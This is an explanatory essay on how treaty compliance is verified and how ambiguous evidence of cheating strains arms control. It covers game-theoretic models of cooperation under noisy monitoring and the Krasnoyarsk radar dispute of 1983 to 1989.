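# Ambiguous evidence of cheating and the collapse of arms control treaties

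## How compliance with an arms agreement is judged

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, give up or declare certain weapons or military activities. Each party has reason to keep its promise only while it believes the others are keeping theirs, so the agreement depends on judgements about whether each state is complying. In the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the two governments made these judgements themselves, without a court or independent inspectorate. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explain that each government collected its own data and decided whether the other had kept its word.

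Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences, the legality of a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, depended on its purpose. The U.S. State Department's article-by-article analysis of the treaty noted that the parties restricted these radars but made an exception for tracking objects in space. A radar for warning of missile attack had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A satellite photograph can show how big a radar building is, where it stands and which way it faces, but not what its operators intend to do with it. In 1983 the United States challenged the Soviet Union over such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the dispute lasted until 1989.

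### From sensor to decision

Four steps lead from a photograph like this to a government's response: monitoring, interpretation, a legal judgement of compliance, and a political response. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, describes much the same sequence but puts the treaty's language first, because analysts need to know exactly what the text limits before they can know what to look for. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that popular usage conflates the two. A government can improve its monitoring by buying more satellites and still be no closer to judging whether a party has complied.

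Most monitoring relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors operating from outside the other country's territory. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (text published by the archive CVCE) gave their use a legal basis by stating that each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal". The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or hide things from them, but Woolf notes that they did not specify what would count as impeding the sensors. From the late 1980s, treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections.

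Arms agreements differ widely in how much verification they provide. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 of them from 0 to 100 on criteria such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspections allowed. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and scoring a treaty as written can overstate how much verification happens in practice. Inspections under the INF Treaty, for example, stopped in 2001, long before the dispute that ended it. Wan and colleagues attribute the outliers more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons.

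This first step is uncertain because sensors have limits and states hide what they do. The U.S. State Department (2020) complained that some governments conceal forbidden activity so thoroughly that it is hard to "pierce the veil" and establish the facts at all.

Analysts then interpret the images and signals, judging which are reliable and comparing sources to build a picture of the other side's forces. More data may settle a point, but Woolf observes that it may also complicate matters if it is unreliable or contradicts what the analysts already have. Intelligence agencies would run these satellites with or without a treaty because they want to know what an adversary can do, but verification often requires a narrower fact, such as how far a particular missile flew from a particular kind of launcher.

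Someone must then compare what monitoring has found with the treaty's text. Lawyers can say what a clause means, but where it is vague or the facts are incomplete, political leaders decide whether it applies. Woolf therefore calls this step essentially political and says that verification is "almost always a matter of judgment". That judgment depends heavily on whether leaders expect the other side to cheat, and people with different expectations would interpret an odd-looking shed at a missile base differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would cheat if it could, and some worked out elaborate scenarios of how it might do so. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

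In the last step, a government that suspects a violation decides how to respond. It can ask for an explanation, privately or in the consultative commission that most of these treaties set up; change its own forces to offset the other side's gain; or leave the treaty. At this stage, the uncertainty is about whether the violation matters enough to act on and whether the government has the will to act. Some American critics of the Cold War treaties thought close monitoring was pointless because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat and the United States to find out but do nothing.

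A state can also respond to suspected violations in a measured way. In 2023 the United States answered what it called Russian violations of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, by withholding data, notifications and flight-test measurements and by refusing to facilitate inspections. It kept to the treaty's numerical limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Such a response, however, leaves the other side with less information the next time it judges compliance.

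### Five kinds of ambiguity

Doubt about a suspected violation can concern whether the act happened, what it was for, whether the agreement's text forbids it, who did it, or whether the accuser can show the proof without exposing its source.

In one recent dispute, the question is whether China conducted a nuclear test at all. On 22 June 2020 a seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up a faint tremor from the direction of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, put its magnitude at 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, as reported in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO (2026), which runs the worldwide network of test-detecting stations, said it could not assess the cause with confidence from its data alone. Its instruments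 had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that.

The two statements are compatible, since the United States may hold other evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), American officials also alleged that China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or firing the device inside a large underground cavity. This is technically plausible, but it means that a weak signal fits the accusation as well as it fits a small earthquake. China's ambassador called the charge "completely unfounded" and a pretext for new American tests, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). An inspection of the site might help, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for inspections,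 still needs nine more ratifications to enter into force.

The Siberian radar belongs under purpose: everyone agreed that the building existed, and the Soviet Union said that it was for tracking satellites.

In other cases the facts are clear and the difficulty lies in the treaty's wording. START barred the parties from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile, and it required any "new type" to differ substantially from the old ones, so that nobody could evade the rule by renaming a missile. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf consider that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States apparently decided not to pursue the matter. The treaty's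 commission agreed instead that a red-painted box on the front of the RS-24's container would distinguish it from the Topol-M. Both governments let a probable violation of some size pass because neither wanted a dispute, which counts against the idea that violations destroy treaties.

Attribution means finding who carried out an act, which is separate from finding whether the act happened. The United Nations inspectors who went to Syria in 2013 had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, but not to identify who had used them.

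An accuser may have good evidence but be unable to use it. A published satellite image reveals how sharp the camera is, and a published intercept reveals which channel the accuser was monitoring, which the other side can then close. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence about the 9M729, the Russian missile at the centre of the INF dispute. It shared that evidence with some NATO allies but not with Russia or the public, so no one else could judge how strong it was.

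The remedy depends on which of the five is involved. Another seismic station may show whether a test took place, but it will not clarify a badly drafted clause.

### False alarms and missed violations

A government judging compliance can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a signal of cheating when the party is complying. A missed violation is cheating that produces no signal, or one that somebody dismisses. According to Woolf's report, no treaty is "100% verifiable", so some risk of both errors always remains.

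The standard of proof determines how that risk is divided between missed violations and false accusations. A government that treats every small tremor near a test site as a nuclear test will miss very few tests, but it will also accuse its neighbour after many earthquakes. If it waits for a signal that only a large explosion could produce, its accusations will nearly always be right, but it will miss small tests. With the same instruments, changing the standard reduces one error only by increasing the other (the next section gives the arithmetic). To reduce both, a government needs better evidence, which usually requires the consent of the suspected state. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

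American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. They accepted that smaller violations might go undetected. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would be politically damaging, so it asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations. Woolf finds that the two standards were much alike in practice. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, promised the Senate in 1988 "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that verification under the INF Treaty would reveal a meaningful deployment.

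The tolerance for small violations made sense because each side had thousands of warheads. A few hidden missiles changed little, so a government could wait for better evidence before accusing the other side. Where a small violation might give the cheater a decisive advantage, waiting is riskier, and a government will be tempted to act on weaker evidence, which means accepting more false alarms.

### Material breach and the right to leave

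Under international law, a party may suspend or end a treaty if the other party commits a "material breach". Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) defines this as either repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". On this wording, even a small violation of an essential provision can be a material breach, so one forbidden missile might qualify.

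The remedies for a material breach depend on how many parties the treaty has. If there are two, the other party can end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. If there are more, the rest can do so together by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party other than the violator can also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A breach of a disarmament treaty could easily meet this condition, since one state's secret arsenal threatens every state that disarmed.

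Invoking a breach brings some duties with it. Under Article 65 the accuser has to notify the other parties, state its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a settlement by peaceful means, and if they find none within twelve months, one of them can call in a conciliation commission. None of this produces a binding ruling on whether the breach occurred. (The United States has signed the convention without ratifying it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.)

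Most arms treaties also contain an easier exit. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* summarises Article XV of that treaty as letting either side withdraw on six months' notice if it considered its "supreme interests" to be in jeopardy. The withdrawing state judges this for itself. It must give the other side an explanation but no proof, and the other side need not have done anything wrong. President George W. Bush gave notice under this article on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited, and it did not base its case for leaving on Russian cheating. Governments insist on such clauses because few would risk their security on a treaty they could never leave.

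A state can suspend its participation in a treaty over a material breach and invoke the withdrawal clause at the same time. The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States suspended its participation on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice under the withdrawal clause. The treaty lapsed that August, which did not require anyone else to accept the charge.

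An accusation of cheating can be true even if the accuser can't prove it, and a treaty can end after an accusation for other reasons. Each case therefore requires separate judgments about whether the accusation was true, whether the accuser could demonstrate it to others, and whether it caused the treaty to fail.

### The annual compliance report

American accusations usually appear in a report that the president must by law submit to Congress every year. The State Department writes it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department uses "violation" only where the government has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. Where it has reason for suspicion but "factual or legal uncertainty remains", it uses "compliance concern". The second term is a sensible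 way to publish an unconfirmed suspicion, and it gives the accused state some warning before any formal charge.

The public text may still contain little that a reader could check, and some findings appear only in secret annexes. When the 2014 edition accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the department neither named the missile nor cited its evidence, and the United States did not release the missile's name until late 2017. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a Federation of American Scientists response to the 2020 edition, is subtitled "Despite Offering Little Evidence". The department also judges its own country's compliance, and in the 2025 edition it found the United States in compliance with all its obligations.

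Officials sometimes allege a violation without waiting for the annual report. In 2019 the department voiced "concerns" about Chinese activity at Lop Nur but did not allege a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The April 2025 edition of the report did not mention Chinese testing, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The direct accusation came ten months later, in a speech at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

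## Why unreliable signals break cooperation between rivals

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of two rivals who would both gain from an agreement but would each gain more by cheating on it. Each player chooses whether to comply or cheat without seeing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by cheating, whether the other complies (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0), so two players who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

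Two rivals who expect to meet again can each threaten to cheat later if the other cheats now, and this may be enough to keep both honest. But neither can carry out the threat sensibly without knowing what the other did. Game theorists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only an unreliable signal of each other's actions, as governments do when they judge treaty compliance from satellite photographs and seismic readings.

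### Tit-for-tat under noise

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament in which strategies for the repeated game played against each other. The winner was tit-for-tat, a simple rule submitted by Anatol Rapoport. A player using it complies in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, thereby punishing cheating at once and forgiving as soon as the cheating stops.

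Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two players are both using it, and one of them, B, wrongly believes that A has cheated. B cheats in the next round, A retaliates in the round after that, and the two continue to take turns cheating. Each player's payoff now alternates between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lead both players to cheat in every round until another mistake breaks the pattern. In the long run, each of the four possible combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25, the same as if each player chose every move by tossing a coin.

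Rarer mistakes delay this decline but do not reduce it. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the long-run payoff is still 2.25. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the strategy's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". He proposed adding some unconditional generosity, so that a player sometimes lets an apparent violation pass.

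The payoffs limit how often a player can forgive without making cheating profitable. Someone who cheats once against a generous player gains 2 immediately. If the cheater then complies and the victim retaliates in the next round, the cheater gets 0 instead of 3. If the victim forgives with probability g, the cheater's expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least 2 only if g is no more than one third (assuming the next round counts as much as this one). Two players who each forgive a third of apparent violations and err in 1% of rounds average about 2.97 per round.

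Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied how such forgiving strategies could evolve in a population of players. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, the generous players could not establish themselves without help from harsher ones, who later disappeared.

A generous player loses most against an opponent who never stops cheating. Tit-for-tat limits such an opponent to a payoff of about 1 per round, but a player who forgives a third of the time gives the cheater an average of 2.33 and gets 0.67. The cheater would still earn more by complying, but that may not reassure a government that cares about its position relative to a rival. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, likewise found that the most forgiving strategies generally did best under noise but were also easier to exploit.

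Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who cheats by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it, so the conflict ends after one exchange. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat. The generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, but the contrite version restored cooperation faster when the other players had adapted to it.

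The noise in their study, however, consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, as when a missile unit breaks a rule its government meant to follow. Contrition helps with such errors because the offender knows about them. If B's sensors raise a false alarm, A has done nothing to be contrite about and will regard B's retaliation as unprovoked. The two sides then take turns retaliating, as they would under plain tit-for-tat. Generosity is the more relevant remedy for false accusations.

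### Punishing after an alarm

A government could instead respond to an alarm by punishing the other side for a fixed period and then going back to complying. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this strategy for cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but they cannot see how much the other members produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces and also if customers buy less. In the model, whenever the market price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms compete freely for a set time and then return to the restricted output.

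For a treaty, the alarm takes the place of the low price, and punishment means that both sides stop complying for T periods. Suppose that a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9). Endless compliance without alarms would then be worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and endless mutual cheating 10. Let p be the chance of an alarm when both comply and q the chance when one side cheats. If V is the value of the deal to each side and P its value at the start of a punishment, then

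V = 3 + 0.9[(1 − p)V + pP], where P = 10(1 − 0.9^T) + 0.9^T V.

Cheating for one period brings an extra 2, so the deal holds only if the added risk of punishment costs at least that much:

0.9(q − p)(V − P) ≥ 2.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results depend heavily on how much more likely an alarm becomes when somebody cheats.

| Chance of an alarm if one side cheats | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Value of the deal to each side | Share of time spent in punishment |
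|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 periods | 27.8 | 13% |
| 25% | 13 periods | 25.0 | 39% |
| 15% | none is long enough | no deal | – |

In the first row, a two-period punishment would impose an expected loss of only 1.7 on a cheater, less than the gain of 2. A three-period punishment would raise the loss to 2.4, enough to deter cheating. Punishing forever would also deter it, but a false alarm would eventually end the agreement for good, reducing the value of complying to 23.8. It is therefore better to punish for no longer than deterrence requires.

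In the last row, even permanent punishment fails to deter cheating. Each side would lose about 12.4 if an alarm ended the deal, but cheating would raise the probability of an alarm by only ten percentage points, so the expected loss from cheating is 1.2. With these payoffs and this rate of false alarms, no punishment of this kind can sustain compliance, even between governments that both want the agreement, unless a cheater has at least a 21% chance of setting off an alarm.

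In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every punishment follows a false alarm, and the players know this. Green and Porter explain that the firms still can't ignore a low price, because they comply only when low prices are punished. If they expected low prices to be overlooked, each firm would start to overproduce.

Green and Porter argued that recurring price wars could be part of how a working cartel holds together, though economists had often read them as a sign that a cartel was breaking up. They gave the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s as a likely example. Porter's estimates for that cartel implied roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. They conceded that few industries fit their assumptions. Treaties fit the model even less closely, since governments that leave a treaty seldom set a date for coming back. The United States offered to reverse the measures it took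 under New START in 2023, so they are closer to the model than its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019.

Governments can also change the standard of proof. Suppose that under a stricter standard, the instruments in the first row raise an alarm in 1% of periods when both sides comply and in 30% when one cheats. The share of violations missed rises from 40% to 70%, but false alarms are so rare that the two sides can tolerate a five-period punishment, and the deal is worth 29.3 instead of 27.8.

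The economist David Pearce argued in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), that punishing mildly on a wider range of evidence usually wastes some of the gains from cooperation, because the weaker evidence distinguishes poorly between good and bad behaviour. Applied to arms control, this means governments should respond severely to strong evidence of cheating and tolerate much of the rest. The advice suits a treaty under which a few missed violations do little harm.

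### When each side sees different evidence

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they know when a punishment has begun, why, and when it will end. Rival governments mostly watch each other with their own satellites and agents, and each keeps what it finds to itself. Game theorists call this private monitoring.

If each side's sensors independently give a false alarm in 5% of periods, there will be an alarm in about 10% of periods, and in 97% of those only one side will see it. That side suspends its compliance. The other side, which saw no alarm, sees its rival building forbidden weapons and cannot tell whether the rival is punishing or cheating. It may start its own punishment, which ends on a different date, and the first side may mistake that punishment for a new violation.

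Private evidence also weakens the reason to punish cheating. A government that trusts the agreement will conclude that its evidence of cheating is probably false and that the other side doesn't know about it. Punishing the other side would then start a conflict that the government could avoid by staying silent. But if both governments reason this way, neither has much reason to fear being punished if it cheats.

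Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish misperception, or imperfect observation of what an adversary did, from misunderstanding, or uncertainty about what the adversary saw or how much it trusts you. They point out that earlier work on cooperation between states mostly assumed public signals and so left out misunderstanding. Their model starts from a game more favorable to cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma. A normal state prefers peace as long as the other side is peaceful too, but each fears that its opponent may be a bad type that always chooses conflict.

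When states that want only security meet repeatedly and see different evidence, one misperception can set off a long spell of conflict. The conflict may become permanent or recur between long periods of peace. An earlier one-shot model by Andrew Kydd suggested that wars between such states should make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated game these wars can remain fairly common even as the chance of any single misperception approaches zero.

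Making unreliable signals public can partly restore cooperation. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studied countries that receive private, unreliable signs of hidden trade barriers. In his model, a country begins its punishment by imposing an explicit tariff, which the other country can recognise as a response. He then asked what the World Trade Organization adds by giving an impartial opinion on whether a violation has occurred. The opinion may be wrong, but both sides hear the same one. In arms control, an international seismic network can also give both sides the same signal, whereas a secret satellite photograph cannot.

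### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

Unlike the players in Green and Porter's model, real governments are unsure whether a rival intends to comply at all, so they have to ask whether an alarm is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating after an alarm, based on the probability the government assigned to cheating beforehand (the prior) and the chances of an alarm under cheating and under compliance.

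A hypothetical monitoring system detects 80% of violations and gives false alarms in 5% of cases where the other side is complying. If the prior probability of cheating is 10%, then in 1,000 such situations the rival cheats in 100 and sets off 80 alarms, while the 900 innocent cases produce 45. An alarm therefore means cheating in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%. If the prior is 2%, there are 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so the probability that an alarm means cheating falls to about 25%. Most alarms are false in the second calculation, even though the sensors are equally good, because cheating is so much rarer.

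O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used this rule to explain why two groups of officials can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same intelligence. He objected to how American intelligence agencies rated treaties in the 1970s. They called verification "high confidence" if it had a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. The rating took no account of false alarms, so a government could score perfectly by declaring a violation every time.

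Whether to accuse also depends on what each mistake would cost. If a false accusation does as much harm as a missed violation, a government should accuse only when it thinks cheating more likely than not, so the officials who began at 10% would accuse and those who began at 2% would not. If a missed violation is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20% and both groups would accuse. (A later section applies the same reasoning to military strikes.)

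The prior probability of cheating depends on the monitoring, because a rival that knows it is being watched closely is less likely to cheat. O'Neill built a game in which an inspected state decides whether to cheat and an observer decides whether to accuse, and he solved it for two detectors. The worse one signalled guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of innocent cases, and the better one in 76% and 10%. Improving the detector cut the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%. Yet the observer's confidence, after a guilty signal, that the other side had cheated fell from 63% to 50%. The signal was stronger evidence, but the observer had much more reason to expect innocence before seeing it.

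The observer was still better off with the better detector. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted treaties that would yield unambiguous evidence, and his example shows that they were asking for the wrong thing. A treaty that deters nearly all cheating will leave its parties with alarms that are hard to interpret, and critics can present that doubt as a flaw in the treaty. His numbers are illustrative, and in another of his examples a better detector led to slightly more cheating because the observer became more careful about accusing. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman found a related paradox, that a government will use verification technology less often as it improves.

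The same circumstantial evidence can also support opposite conclusions. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash of light near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion, and some commentators suspected South Africa or Israel. Others replied that no one would choose such a rough sea for a test. O'Neill observes that a state that wanted to hide a test might choose the place for that reason.

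### Downs and Rocke on arms control

George Downs and David Rocke brought this kind of analysis to arms races. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which they wrote with Randolph Siverson, lists several sources of uncertainty beyond faulty sensors. A state may misrepresent its intentions, and intelligence about its forces may be poor. Even when the facts are known, a rival may misinterpret them, and leaders may not fully control what their own side does.

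In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated two states trying to slow an arms race through their actions, without formal negotiation. Richard Garwin had proposed a similar approach in 1985. Under his plan, the United States would take half of its nuclear forces out of service, invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the cut permanent if the Soviets did so.

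The simulated state did not know whether its opponent would copy its last move, keep building regardless, or cautiously answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The researchers also built in a perceptual bias. They say a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, but a smaller one would be "historically naive". If they are right about the size of the bias, states have little room for error when they try to restrain each other without agreed inspections. A state that sees its own concession as large and the reply as small may stop before the other side has finished responding.

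In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1990) applied the theory to maintaining existing treaties. A later article challenged the view, associated with Abram and Antonia Chayes, that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment and that apparent violations usually come from vague wording or a lack of capacity. Retaliating over minor apparent violations risks what Axelrod had called "a long echo of alternating retaliations", which is what happens to tit-for-tat under noise.

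Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties. They thought this was because states tend to choose agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway.

They used the example of two countries cutting tariffs that would otherwise stand at 100% to show why more ambitious treaties are harder to enforce. The threat of two periods of punishment was enough to sustain a treaty that lowered tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment could support a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of the treaty. If the same is true of weapons, a good record under modest treaties is little evidence of whether a demanding one would survive a disputed warning of cheating.

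### What the models leave out

In all of these models, a cheater makes a limited gain and its rival can punish it afterward. With the payoffs used above, losing all future cooperation lowers a state's payoff by at most 18, so even flawless monitoring cannot deter a state that expects to gain more than that from cheating once. If the violation would let the cheater disarm or dominate its rival, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it. Better monitoring would give earlier warning, but the inspected state may refuse it for fear of exposing its weaknesses.

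The models also assume that both sides know what counts as cheating. O'Neill reviewed twelve charges of Soviet violations that the Reagan administration had made by 1987, along with the Arms Control Association's replies. Six of the disputes were mainly about facts, but four were wholly or partly about what a treaty's words meant.

Finally, the players are single decision-makers with stable aims, while a real government contains both supporters and opponents of the treaty, and an election can change which of them judges the evidence. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* treats this volatility as one influence on how rivals design their agreements. O'Neill notes that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening the treaties, so an accusation may reflect politics in the accusing country as much as conduct in the accused one.

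## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

The American accusation about the radar near Krasnoyarsk was true, and the Soviet government eventually admitted it. The ABM Treaty still remained in force for more than twelve years after the admission, until the United States withdrew from it for other reasons.

### What the treaty forbade

The treaty forbade each country to deploy a nationwide missile defence or lay the base for one. A country can build interceptor missiles fairly quickly, but the large phased-array radars that guide them take years. The negotiators therefore expected a country planning a nationwide defence to start with the radars, and they wanted the other side to have those years of warning.

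Both countries also needed large radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b), in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new ones only on the edge of the country, facing outward. According to Atomic Archive, a radar in that position does little to help defend the country's interior. An agreed statement that capped the power of other large phased-array radars exempted space-tracking radars, which could be built anywhere.

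### What the satellites found

In July 1983, an American satellite first detected the site near the village of Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed American satellite pictures, estimated in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) that construction had probably begun at least two years before the discovery.

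The analysts were already watching four radars of the same new type, which they believed were all for warning of missile attack. Abalakovo's receiver building was as long as those at the three more advanced sites and looked likely to reach the same height, 86 metres. Its antennas also leaned back at the same angle, 20 degrees, which suited tracking warheads as they rose above the horizon. The older Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. Abalakovo faced north-east across Siberia, where it filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage. The nearest border was about 760 kilometres to the south.

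The United States raised the matter that autumn in the treaty's consultative commission, and Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Reagan approved the American counter-arguments for his negotiators in *National Security Decision Directive 313* of August 1988 (State Department Office of the Historian). They were mostly geometrical. The radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. It would miss the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. Satellites in medium and high orbits would seldom cross its field of view, and other Soviet radars could track them better. Anyone who knew where the radar stood and which way it faced could check much of this without secret intelligence.

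### Two disputes in Washington

Americans argued about whether the radar broke the treaty and, separately, about whether it was part of a planned missile defence.

Many of Reagan's critics agreed with him that the radar violated the treaty. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon recalls in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Paul Warnke, who had run President Carter's arms control agency, told Congress so at least twice. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, criticised the Soviet position in print.

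John Pike and Jonathan Rich disagreed. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), they called the Soviet explanation "fairly credible". They thought the site so bad for early warning that "late warning radar" would be a better name, since a radar at Tiksi, on the Arctic coast, would have detected missiles coming over the Pole several minutes sooner. They also thought routine space tracking unlikely, because they estimated that Abalakovo could track fewer than a tenth of the satellites then in orbit. But it was well placed to guide weapons against satellites passing over Soviet territory, and the treaty exempted satellite tracking whatever its purpose. Pike and Rich considered whether planners had simply wanted a site near a railway, but rejected the idea because the Soviet Union had plenty of experience of building in the Arctic. Soviet sources later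 showed that they were wrong to reject it.

The second dispute concerned how dangerous the radar was. A "battle manager" is a radar that tracks incoming warheads and directs interceptors at them. Pentagon officials warned that Krasnoyarsk might be an early piece of a nationwide system. Twenty senators went further in a June 1988 letter to Reagan, attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. They wrote that the radar was near important missile bases, that it would have about ten times the power of the radars once planned for an American nationwide defence, and that its location so far inland reduced warning time by at least six minutes. This "strongly" suggested to them that the Soviet Union intended it for battle management.

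The CIA was less sure. Its deputy director for intelligence, Robert Gates, told Congress in a written answer that such radars were fixed and "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, and that nuclear explosions might black them out. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Gates also described a debate among analysts over whether such radars would suit a missile defence at all. The radar's design also gave reason for doubt. According to Bunn (1990), in *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, it was reportedly meant to work at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. Low-frequency radars are good at detecting objects at long range, but they track them less accurately and are easier to blind with a nuclear blast.

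By June 1986 an internal CIA report had correctly concluded that the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network and that its builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and stay near transport (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The agency kept the report secret until 2000.

Because the site was poor for early warning, the senators and the two sceptics had each concluded that the radar must be for something else. Neither group gave enough weight to the possibility that Soviet planners would accept a worse radar, and break a treaty, to avoid building in the far north.

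Satellite photographs could not show whether the radar was for early warning or missile defence. Under the 1988 instructions, American negotiators were to say that comparing radars by their visible features would yield "only ambiguous conclusions" about their purpose. The finding of a violation did not depend on the radar's purpose, because the treaty forbade both kinds at that site.

### The visit and the countercharges

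In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took three members of Congress to see the radar, along with some of their staff, an American scientist and several journalists. They took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. Bunn reports that they found shoddy construction, fragile windows on most floors, a reliance on outside power and no protection against nuclear blast. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the group, said that it would be an early-warning radar if switched on, and "not a very good one, either".

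These findings were strong evidence against the battle-manager theory but did not affect the legal charge, because the treaty banned inland early-warning radars regardless of their quality. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the tour itself as more interesting than anything the visitors saw, and suggested that it might be a way to tacitly acknowledge a mistake. On 23 October Gorbachev told George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantlement.

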